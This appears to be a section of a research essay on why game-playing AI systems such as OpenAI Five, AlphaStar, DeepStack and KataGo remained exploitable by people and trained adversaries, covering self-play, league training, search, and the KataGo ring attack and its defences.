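Brockman also wrote on Twitter that the hand-written scripts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but that the program could still learn to deal with things like invisibility. A future version might have learned this, but the ten-win team was playing the version that OpenAI had put online.

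### Average strength and worst-case weakness

The Arena is very good evidence of OpenAI Five's average strength. Even excluding abandoned games, it won 99 percent of its matches against thousands of teams, including some very strong ones. This makes it unlikely that it beat OG because of luck or because OG was badly prepared.

Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether people could consistently exploit OpenAI Five, which the 99.4 percent win rate doesn't measure. One team beat the program ten times in a row, but without those losses its win rate would have been only slightly higher, at 99.6 percent.

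The streak is better evidence of the worst case. A team with a 69 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about one time in 40, so this team's real chance was probably higher than 69 percent. That means OpenAI Five's exploitability was probably at least 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.5. The estimate is rough because the streak was the best result among thousands of teams, and the method may have worked less well at first.

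Before the event, gwern had suggested a similar standard. He wrote that if the whole Dota 2 community worked together and still could not force the program into long games or beat it with some gimmick, then it was very good. OpenAI Five did well by that standard but did not fully meet it.

OpenAI later obtained, incidentally, a much higher lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability. After the Arena, its researchers trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their training set-up. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the older program's exploitability was at least 0.48, close to the maximum. But Rerun learned through self-play and was probably just a better player. Its wins show how far OpenAI Five was from perfect play, but they don't reveal a particular weakness, and a human team could not necessarily have copied them.

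A more direct way to look for weaknesses is to train a program specifically to beat the agent. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon, did this with four of its agents, and each opposing program won about 100 percent of its games after 3 million training steps. But the strongest agent won all five games against an intermediate human player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The testers reported that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

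Pokémon battles are turn-based and much simpler than Dota 2, so the same kind of exploiter might take far longer to train against OpenAI Five, or might find a strategy that no human could carry out. But the Pokémon agents, like KataGo, could beat very good players and still lost almost every game to an opponent trained against them. OpenAI Five could have had the same weakness despite its high win rate in the Arena.

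## Why did so much training leave weaknesses that people could find?

Training corrects a policy only in the situations that its training opponents create. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained mostly against programs that had learned in much the same way, so if none of those programs used a certain tactic, millions more games against them did not prepare either system for it. OpenAI tried to address this by randomising the conditions of its training games, and DeepMind by training agents to look for weaknesses. DeepMind's tests suggest that its method made AlphaStar much harder for other programs to exploit, but they could not show what weaknesses people would find. Neither system learned from the games it lost to people, so the tactics they found kept working.

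### What a training game can correct

Both programs practiced far more than any person could. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals put AlphaStar's total at roughly 200 years of play. OpenAI Five's total was 45,000 years.

Reinforcement learning can fix a mistake only if the agent gets into the situation where it makes the mistake and the opponent punishes that mistake. The agent also has to try something better by chance, often enough for the benefit to stand out from the luck of individual games.

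Against MaNa, AlphaStar marched its whole army home whenever two units raided its base. This habit loses games only if the opponent keeps raiding and makes good use of the time the army spends marching. If an agent's training opponents raid once and then do something else, marching home works well enough, and the agent may never learn to leave a few units behind.

In a new situation, the network's response depends on what it learned in similar ones. This usually works. Almost every game contains positions that did not occur in the program's training, and both programs still beat nearly everyone. But a response that training has not tested may be a bad one.

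An agent can also be very unlikely to find a better response by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Flying units might be stronger, but the agent has no practice with them, so it loses more often when it builds a few. Training then makes it less likely to build them again. To discover their value, it would have to happen to perform a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

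OpenAI had this problem with Roshan, the monster that drops valuable items. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill him. By the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI solved this by randomizing Roshan's health in each training game, anywhere from zero to the full amount, so that the heroes sometimes met a Roshan they could beat.

When an agent trains against copies of itself, its opponents share its weaknesses. If neither side can use flying units well, neither gets much practice defending against them.

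A strong agent can also win so easily in one way that it rarely loses because of its other faults. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind tightened the limit on AlphaStar's actions, its play was "a little bit degenerate". It often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after the change. Vinyals and colleagues found something similar in smaller training runs. Doubling the number of actions an agent could take lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. They suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of units than on learning different strategies.

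OpenAI Five could also have faults that made it lose games without reducing its reward much. OpenAI rewarded it for winning, but also for things like gaining gold and damaging buildings, which gave it more frequent feedback. While debugging, someone on the team discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55 percent of its games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the total reward stayed about the same.

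### How self-play can go round in circles

Even when an opponent punishes a mistake, fixing it can bring back an old one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if each version of an agent always makes the one throw that beats the previous version, the versions go from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock.

| Version | Throw | Win rate against the previous version | Win rate against the version before that | Exploitability |
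|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 0.5 |
| 2 | Paper | 100% | – | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scissors | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 4 | Rock | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

Version 4 is the same as version 1. A researcher who compared each version only with the one before would see progress every time, but the agent never gets harder to exploit.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains against every past version equally. If the past versions are half rock and half paper, the best response is still paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes the best response only when paper becomes more common. Over time, the collection of past versions approaches one third of each throw, a mixture that nobody can exploit. Vinyals and colleagues note that fictitious self-play converges in this way for two-player zero-sum games in general.

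However, this guarantee applies only to the mixture. The newest version still always makes the same throw, and anyone who knows which one can beat it every time. On the ladder, people faced one AlphaStar network for each race, not a mixture of all the agents that DeepMind had trained. A single network can vary its strategy from game to game, but AlphaStar's Protoss agent used the same opening in every game where Liu could identify the opening.

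### OpenAI Five's opponents and random conditions

OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against most opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest self.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing 20 percent of games against older versions would not be enough to stop the cycle. Suppose the latest version throws rock and the older versions are evenly divided between the three throws. The agent then faces rock in about 87 percent of its games, and paper and scissors in about 7 percent each. Paper is still its best throw, with an average score of 90 percent, so the agent switches to paper as before.

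Dota 2 is more forgiving because players can see much of what their opponents are doing and respond to it. An agent can therefore learn one response to the latest version of itself and another to an older one. Playing against old versions maintains the agent's earlier skills, but it can't prepare the agent for a strategy that no version has used.

OpenAI chose the older versions partly by how hard they were to beat. Each had a score q, and the program chose it with a probability proportional to e^q. Whenever the current version beat an old one, the old one's score fell:

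$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

N is the number of old versions and p_i is the probability of choosing version i. Dividing by p_i compensates for some versions playing more often than others, so how fast a version's score falls depends only on how often the current version beats it. If the old version won, its score did not change. Versions that had become easy to beat therefore gradually dropped out of training.

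OpenAI also tried to make the games themselves more varied. It chose the heroes at random and varied their starting gold, armour, speed and other attributes, as well as the order in which they improved their abilities. It also removed some items from each hero's usual list and added others that people often buy for that hero. These additions were the system's only use of data from human games.

These changes made particular surprises, like Pajkatt's early Magic Wand in 2017, less dangerous. But Berner and colleagues point out that a team with randomly chosen items usually plays worse than one with OpenAI's standard items. OpenAI Five therefore saw unusual items mostly when its opponents were weaker. A person who picks the same item as part of a plan may be much more dangerous.

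Unusual plans are harder to prepare for with randomisation. OpenAI could change a hero's starting gold by altering a number, but no such setting would make five copies of the program avoid fights for 40 minutes and attack undefended buildings. The copies would have to learn to do that in training, which was unlikely if grouping up worked.

During training, OpenAI noticed that the five heroes tended to move down one lane together and fight anyone they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To discourage this, OpenAI began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that this made little difference, at least early in training. The final program still relied heavily on group fights, which left it open to split-pushing in the Arena.

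Training could not fix some of OpenAI Five's faults because hand-written scripts controlled those parts of its play. The scripts bought items, moved the courier and decided which items each hero carried ready for use. The network therefore could not learn to buy more wards, no matter how many games it lost to invisible heroes.

Berner and colleagues say they gave the network control of more actions as the project went on. Sometimes, they say, it quickly learned never to use a new action, and then failed to learn anything that depended on using it well. OpenAI Five still used some scripts by the time it could beat professionals, and OpenAI saw no reason to replace them.

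### The roles in AlphaStar's league

DeepMind dealt with the problem more directly by training some agents specifically to beat others. Its league trained twelve agents at a time, in three roles.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents and main exploiters that give it trouble (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | It continues training |
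| Main exploiter | 3, one for each race | Current main agents, and sometimes their past versions while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | It starts again from imitation of human play |
| League exploiter | 6, two for each race | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | It has a 25% chance of starting again |

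DeepMind later put the main agents on the ladder. A main exploiter only had to beat those agents, and could be terrible against everyone else. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

When an exploiter started over, a frozen copy of it stayed in the league, so the main agents could keep practising against the trick it had found.

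TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun how AlphaStar had left a gap in a wall of buildings, as human players often do, and plugged it with a single unit. Vinyals said AlphaStar learned this from ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" from the exploiters, since one of them would probably slip through any gap it left open.

### How the league chose opponents

With hundreds of past players in the league, choosing opponents at random would waste most games on players that the main agent already beat. DeepMind instead used a method it calls prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the current agent's probability of beating a given player, that player's weight is

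$$f(x) = (1 - x)^p$$

The probability of choosing a player is its weight divided by the total weight of all players. A larger p puts more emphasis on difficult opponents. The paper's main text gives no value for p, but p = 2 is convenient for an example.

Suppose the league contains three players, and the agent beats them in 95, 90 and 30 percent of games. Their weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.70² = 0.49. The hardest opponent's share is

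$$\frac{0.49}{0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.49} \approx 0.975$$

The table compares this with other ways of choosing.

| Method | Opponent it beats 95% of the time | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | Hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| p = 1 | 5.9% | 11.8% | 82.4% |
| p = 2 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| p = 2, after the agent's win rate against the hardest opponent rises from 30% to 80% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |

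These shares cover only the games to which the rule applied. Main agents chose from all past players in only half their games, so the hardest opponent in the example would take up about 49 percent of all their games, plus perhaps some of the 15 percent for troublesome opponents.

The advantage is much larger when the league has many players. In a league of 900, an agent might beat 899 players in 95 percent of games and the remaining one in only 30 percent. If the agent faced every player equally often, the difficult one would appear in about one game in 900. With p = 2, it would appear in about 18 percent of games. Vinyals and colleagues give this as a reason for using the rule, since exploits are rare and an agent that trains for a good average can ignore them.

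But the rule only chooses among players in the league. If none of them uses a strategy, the main agents never practise against it, whatever the value of p. And when an exploiter finds a trick, the main agents practise against that exploiter's version of it. For example, AlphaStar had learned some defence against cannon rushes, but ladder players could still beat it by arranging the buildings differently.

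An exploiter that always lost would get no useful feedback, so DeepMind matched struggling exploiters with opponents nearer their own level. It weighted each possible opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of beating that opponent. This weight is highest when the two sides are equally likely to win.

### The pull towards human play

DeepMind used human games throughout training. It penalized all agents whenever their choices diverged from those of the network trained to imitate people. In some training games, it also rewarded main agents for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, including its first 20 buildings and units.

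Human data was essential for making a strong player. Vinyals and colleagues tested different uses of it in smaller training runs. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, well below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot. An agent that learned only by imitation reached 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 1,020. Adding a penalty for moving away from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540.

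Human games exposed AlphaStar to many strategies it might never have discovered on its own, such as those using flying units. But these games came from ordinary ladder play, where people were trying to beat each other, not confuse a computer program. A trick that any sensible person would stop is probably rare in such games. The penalty would have discouraged the league's agents from trying it, even if it would have worked against them. This may help explain why AlphaStar could handle complicated professional strategies and still lose to very simple ones, though nobody has tested that explanation.

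### Did the league make AlphaStar harder to exploit?

Adding exploiters to the training league made AlphaStar's main agents stronger in tests against other programs. DeepMind trained several smaller leagues, using one map and only games between two Protoss players, and rated their main agents against a common set of opponents. Main agents that trained only with each other reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. An agent rated 1,824 would win between 67 and 76 percent of games against one rated 1,540, depending on which of the paper's two versions of the rating formula is used.

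DeepMind also compared the leagues as groups. Each side uses the mixture of its agents that is hardest for the other side to exploit, and the score is the expected result. Vinyals and colleagues report that the league with only main agents scored 6 percent, the one with main exploiters 35 percent, and the full league 62 percent.

Another experiment compared methods of choosing opponents. DeepMind measured forgetting by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any past version and averaging it over training.

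| Training method | Rating | Win rate against its most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with more games against difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version produced a strong agent that forgot a lot. On average, some past version beat it more often than not. Yet its rating was only 21 points below that of the agent with mixed training, which would be expected to win about 51 or 52 percent of games between the two. As with OpenAI Five's record in the Arena, a good average could hide a serious weakness. OpenAI Five's training mix was closer to the forgetful agent's, so it may have forgotten more than AlphaStar. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI Five's mix included some older versions and Dota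 2 is a different game.

DeepMind also tested the full league against 17 agents that it had kept out of training. Each followed a particular human strategy, such as a cannon rush or an early attack with flying units. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents beat a steadily growing share of these strategies as training went on. (The caption of their graph describes the reverse, but the label on the axis and the text agree that AlphaStar improved.)

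This is better evidence than results against familiar opponents, but the test was fairly easy to pass. AlphaStar had to win more than 80 of 160 games, so a strategy that won nearly half of them would still count as beaten. The 17 agents had also trained without exploiters and may have been weaker players. DeepMind had included cannon rushes in this test, but on the ladder the final Zerg agent still lost most of its games against attacks from buildings placed next to its base.

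The main exploiters' ratings fell during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. This is plausible, because each new exploiter had to start again and find a weakness in a stronger opponent. But the ratings came from games against the whole league, so an exploiter that learned one narrow trick could beat the current main agents and still get a low rating because it lost to almost everyone else.

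There is stronger evidence that the main agents were not just cycling between strategies. DeepMind searched the results for groups of three players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 percent of games. It found about 3 million such groups with at least one exploiter, or about one in 40 of all possible groups of three, so StarCraft contains many rock-paper-scissors relationships. But it found only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. There were fewer main agents than exploiters, but even if they made up just a quarter of the league, those 200 would be only about one in 9,000 of the possible groups of three main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so most of their progress was real.

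### Why artificial exploiters could not find everything

An exploiter can reveal an agent's weaknesses but can't rule out others. Its win rate is only a lower bound on exploitability, so if one exploiter wins just 30 percent of its games, another opponent might still win every game.

DeepMind's exploiters trained for four billion steps, which took about 22 hours at the training system's usual speed and amounted to well over a million ten-minute games. MaNa needed six games to find a way to beat AlphaStar. The exploiters were slower learners than a human player, and they also searched for weaknesses in a completely different way.

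An exploiter learned mainly from whether it won or lost. MaNa's raids were useful because he used the time they gained to build Immortals, then attacked with them. An exploiter that happened to try the same raids but wasted that time would probably still lose, so training would do little to make it repeat them. A person can see AlphaStar's army turn round in response to a raid and realise that this is useful before winning a game with it.

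The exploiters also started from the same imitation of human play as the agents they were trying to beat, and learned by the same method. If this method made some tactic hard to discover, the exploiters were likely to miss it for the same reason the main agents had never learned to stop it.

League training was good at removing weaknesses that other programs could find, and people must have been able to find many of these too. But the overlap was only partial, since an exploiter might find an attack that requires more precise control than any human has. DeepMind therefore could not judge from success against exploiters how many weaknesses people could still find.

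### Why the same trick worked again

Both programs' weights were fixed when they played people, so any weakness was still there in the next game. Their networks' memory did not help because it covered only the current game. AlphaStar's inputs, for example, went back only to the start of that game.

The programs also had no way to recognise an opponent. Berner and colleagues list everything OpenAI Five received at each step, including unit positions, the heroes' items and the time until certain events. Nothing in the list identifies the players or their earlier results, so at the start of a game OpenAI Five could not tell a team that had just won nine times in a row with one plan from a team that had never played before.

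Human players could remember what had worked, discuss it and watch recordings of other people's games. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each game gives a team one chance in 1,000 of discovering a trick. A team that plays three games has only a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. But over as many games as people played in the Arena, the probability that at least one team finds it is

$$1 - 0.999^{7257} \approx 0.999$$

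If the team that finds a trick explains it online, other players don't have to find it themselves. Sharing helps most with tricks that are easy to copy, like those that beat the 2017 bot, and much less with the split-pushing plan that won ten games in the Arena. AlphaStar's ladder opponents got the replays only after the test, too late to use what they learned.

Developers could still improve the programs, as they did with the 2017 bot after it lost to Pajkatt. But someone had to notice the problem and understand it well enough to fix it.

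A professional team can change its plan after a single loss, but OpenAI Five could not easily have adapted that quickly by continuing to train on its Arena games. Each training update used up to about 2.9 million time steps, or roughly 147 full-length games. The ten games that it lost to the most successful team would have supplied about 7 percent of the data for an update of that size, and the program needed many thousands of updates to learn the game.

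### Adapting during a game

Fixed weights explain why a trick worked again in the next game, but not why AlphaStar kept making the same mistake within one game. A network with memory can respond to what has happened so far in a game even if its weights don't change. For example, it could leave some units at home after the second raid.

AlphaStar kept walking its army into the same underground Lurkers for several minutes because it had not learned to respond well when its attacks failed. Changing the weights between games would not have helped until training had produced a good response. To learn one, AlphaStar would have needed to face opponents that repeatedly punished the mistake, and to try something different often enough to discover what worked.

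AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were vulnerable because their fixed policies contained mistakes and people could play against those policies more than once. A program that never adapts can still be impossible to exploit, like a rock-paper-scissors player that always throws at random.

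## Would searching ahead during play have made these systems harder to exploit?

Search might have made AlphaStar and OpenAI Five harder to exploit, but it would not have made them safe. Nobody has tested it on either system. The evidence that search helps comes from poker, where a program that worked out a new strategy at every decision passed a test that programs with stored strategies failed badly. But in Go, an opponent that loses to amateurs won most of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

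### What search could have done about the transport raid

A program that searches tries several actions in a model of the game, follows each one forward, estimates who is winning at the point where it stops, and picks the action with the best result. It therefore does not have to act on its policy's first choice, which may be bad in an unfamiliar position.

When MaNa's Warp Prism dropped two Immortals in AlphaStar's base during his January 2019 raids, a searching program could have compared marching the whole army home, sending back a few Stalkers, and ignoring the raid to attack. In a simulation of the first plan, the Warp Prism flies off when the army arrives and returns once the army has left. A minute later, AlphaStar has gained nothing and MaNa has more Immortals. The other plans would probably look better, and the program could discover this without having met such a raid in training.

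Searching ahead would have helped here only if the simulated MaNa repeated the raid. Programs that learn through self-play normally predict the opponent's moves with their own policy, so if AlphaStar's policy would not have repeated the raid, the simulated MaNa might not have either. The simulation would also have had to run long enough to include the next raid. If it stopped as soon as the transport left, marching home would look like a complete success, because the raid would be over and the base still standing.

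Search should therefore help most with mistakes that have quick and visible consequences. On the ladder, AlphaStar kept trying to place a building where the game didn't allow it, and for several minutes it walked its army into the same Lurkers. Looking a few seconds ahead might have stopped both. Its failure to build better units against MaNa would have been harder to correct, because the consequences came much later. Cannon rushes that AlphaStar had not scouted would have been harder still to handle, because the program would have had to infer an attack it could not see.

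### Why neither program searched

Vinyals and colleagues briefly explain why AlphaStar did not search ahead, writing that its approach "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". A Go program has a perfect model, because the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. To search ahead, a StarCraft program would have to simulate every unit on the map in steps of 45 milliseconds, or about 1,300 steps for a minute of play, without data on where most of the enemy's units are. Many earlier StarCraft programs combined search with hand-written rules, but none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player.

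The number of possible actions is another obstacle to searching ahead. AlphaStar had about 10^26 choices at each step. OpenAI Five had at least 8,000 actions for each hero, so its team of five had at least 8,000^5, or about 3 × 10^19, combinations.

A program does not have to search through every combination. AlphaStar could have compared the three plans above and let its policy fill in the individual orders. But simulating one minute of play takes about 160 decisions for each player, so 20 simulations of each plan would need

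$$3 \times 20 \times 160 \times 2 \approx 19{,}000$$

passes through the network to inform one decision. AlphaStar made a new decision every 370 milliseconds on average.

That time limit alone would not rule out search. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo needs over an hour per move for ten million visits on high-end consumer hardware. (A visit is one step of the search, which usually adds one new position.) At that speed, KataGo could fit up to about 1,000 visits into 370 milliseconds. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Time is a much bigger problem in StarCraft because a useful simulation takes so many steps.

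OpenAI Five could search during the draft because the number of line-ups was manageable, both sides could see every choice, and OpenAI had calculated the win probabilities in advance, but none of this was true once the game began.

DeepMind later tried a form of search in StarCraft. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), it trained agents only on recorded human games, 1.4 million of them. Some agents used a version of MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of a game and searches within it. The best agents generally did better than pure imitation by using a learned estimate of who was winning, either in training or during play.

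This suggests that search can be useful in StarCraft even with an imperfect model. But Mathieu and colleagues rated their agents against seven computer opponents, so their results cannot show whether search would have made the agents harder for people to exploit.

### Poker programs that looked up their strategy

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share up to five face-up cards. They bet over four rounds and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for a program to store a strategy for each.

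Until 2016, the best programs instead solved a much smaller version of the game, with around 10^14 situations. This version treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, the program found the stored situation most like the real one and followed the strategy for it.

Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested such programs in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, using a simple opponent called local best response. This opponent has access to the tested program's strategy, so after each action it can calculate how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that if the program doesn't fold, neither side will bet again.

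Suppose the pot contains B chips, local best response must add c chips to stay in, and it is considering raising by a further a chips. If f is the probability that the program folds and w is the probability of beating the hands that don't fold, the raise is worth

$$U(a) = fB + (1-f)\left[w(B+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right]$$

For example, suppose the pot is 10 and local best response can stay in for free. It has a 60 percent chance of winning if nobody bets again, so not betting is worth 6. If it bets 10, the program folds 40 percent of its hands, and local best response beats the remaining hands half the time. The bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (10 − 5) = 7, so local best response bets.

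This simple method won by very large margins. Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, losing only 12 and 17 on average. Against local best response, they lost 4,020 and 3,302. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition but was easier to exploit.

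Lisý and Bowling also tested a much larger stored strategy that distinguished every hand but included only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost to it when restricted to those sizes, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 actions.

The program can misjudge an unusual bet because it has to treat it as a size it already covers. If it covers only pot-sized and all-in bets, for instance, it may treat a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized one. Calling a pot-sized bet breaks even with a hand that wins a third of the time, but calling the larger bet takes one that wins 40 percent of the time. The program would therefore wrongly treat a hand that wins 35 percent of the time as worth calling.

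AlphaStar had a similar problem with MaNa's raids. It responded to an unfamiliar situation in a way that worked in more familiar ones. The comparison is only approximate, though, because nobody had given AlphaStar a list of permitted situations.

### DeepStack solves the situation in front of it

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that stores no complete strategy. Whenever the program has to act, it solves the part of the game that starts from the current cards and bets, chooses an action, and discards the solution. It uses the opponent's actual bet in its calculation, so it does not have to round the bet to a predefined size.

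Searching ahead is harder in poker than in Go, where nothing is hidden, because the best move depends on which hands the opponent might hold. The opponent's earlier bets give clues, but interpreting them requires knowing how the opponent would have bet with other hands. DeepStack therefore keeps two lists as it plays. One gives the probability of each hand it might hold, given how it has played. The other gives the amount the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. DeepStack looks for a strategy that won't let the opponent expect to win more than the amounts in the second list, which keeps its new strategy consistent with its earlier play.

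DeepStack looks ahead to the end of the current betting round or, in the last two rounds, to the end of the game. When it stops before the end of the game, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth. Limiting the search to four actions cuts the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes for future actions cuts it to about 10^7, which DeepStack can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

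Moravčík and colleagues prove a limit on how exploitable this kind of search can be. If the network's estimates are off by less than ε and the program makes T rounds of improvements to its solution, then

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Better estimates lower the first term, and four times as many rounds halve the second. However, the proof does not cover the version that played people, because that version considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

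Local best response did not find a weakness in that version either.

| Program | How it chose actions | Most that local best response won |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | Stored strategy | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | Stored strategy | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | Stored strategy | 3,302 |
| Larger strategy with every hand | Stored strategy | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | New solution at each decision | Lost at least 383 |

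DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Eleven of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant.

These results make a strong case for search, but DeepStack differed from the stored-strategy programs in other ways too. Most of the older programs treated different hands as identical. The larger strategy did not, and local best response won much less from it, so some of DeepStack's advantage probably came from telling different hands apart.

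Local best response can also miss weaknesses. When it used only the bet sizes that the larger strategy knew, it lost 536, although a perfect opponent using the same sizes would have won 90. Timbers and colleagues found that, against a player who acted at random, it won only about 65 percent of what was available, while their own method, which learns a best response, won 99 percent. DeepStack could therefore have a weakness that takes more than one step of lookahead to find.

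A stored strategy can also be very hard to exploit if the game is small enough. Cepheus, a program from 2015, used an 11-terabyte stored strategy to essentially solve a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. Search is useful in no-limit poker because nobody can store a strategy that good for it. StarCraft and Dota 2 are also much too large for a complete stored strategy, so the no-limit result is relevant to them.

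DeepStack did not learn from its opponents. Moravčík and colleagues describe its strategy as static, because the same situation always leads to the same probabilities. If somebody found a trick against DeepStack, it would keep working, as a trick against AlphaStar would.

### An attack that survived ten million visits

KataGo has the whole Go board as input and can compute exactly what each move does, two advantages that a StarCraft program would lack. Wang and colleagues still trained an opponent that beat KataGo, using a trick that KataGo's search usually failed to detect.

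The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. A human amateur can see the danger and capture the smaller group first.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the attack worked as KataGo searched more.

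| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.22 |

Search helped, but only a very large amount made much difference. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent.

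KataGo's search relies on the same network that makes the original mistake. The network suggests which moves to examine and estimates who is winning in the positions they lead to. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows, the search repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + cP\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of those visits that tried this move, and c is a constant. If all moves have similar estimated results, the search visits them roughly in proportion to P.

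Suppose, as an invented example, that capturing the ring takes three moves by the attacker and that KataGo's network gives each of them a probability of one in 1,000. The network also rates the ring as safe until the moment of capture, so its evaluations don't steer the search towards those moves. With 4,096 visits, about four go to the first move. Even with ten million, the expected number that follow all three is about 0.01. In a real game the capture eventually gets close enough for the search to reach it, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

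AlphaStar could have had the same problem with the transport raids. If its network assigned a low probability to a second raid and scored the march home as safe, a search using that network would have spent little time on sequences in which the army marched home and another raid followed.

Wang and colleagues also found an attack that search countered more easily. This earlier attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but 15 percent when KataGo searched with only eight visits per move. When the attacker predicted KataGo's search accurately instead of assuming that KataGo did not search, its win rate rose to 88 percent. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

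At least one other searching program had such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues had trained an opponent against their own copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90 percent of its Go games when the AlphaZero copy did not search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits.

### A person learned the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team that attacked KataGo, studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that his team did not run.

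He won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anybody. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the trick against several leading Go programs.

Pelrine's wins are better evidence of an exploit than anything from StarCraft or Dota 2, and they show that a program that searches ahead can have a weakness people can use repeatedly. But Pelrine learned the method from a program that had trained against KataGo, while MaNa and the Arena teams found theirs by playing.

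### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. This soon stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a newer version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It won 47 percent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent against KataGo using 100,000, still by capturing rings.

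Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This change should have fixed the problem if the convolutional network had caused it.

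| Defence | Attack | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| The same defence, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker from the arms race | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
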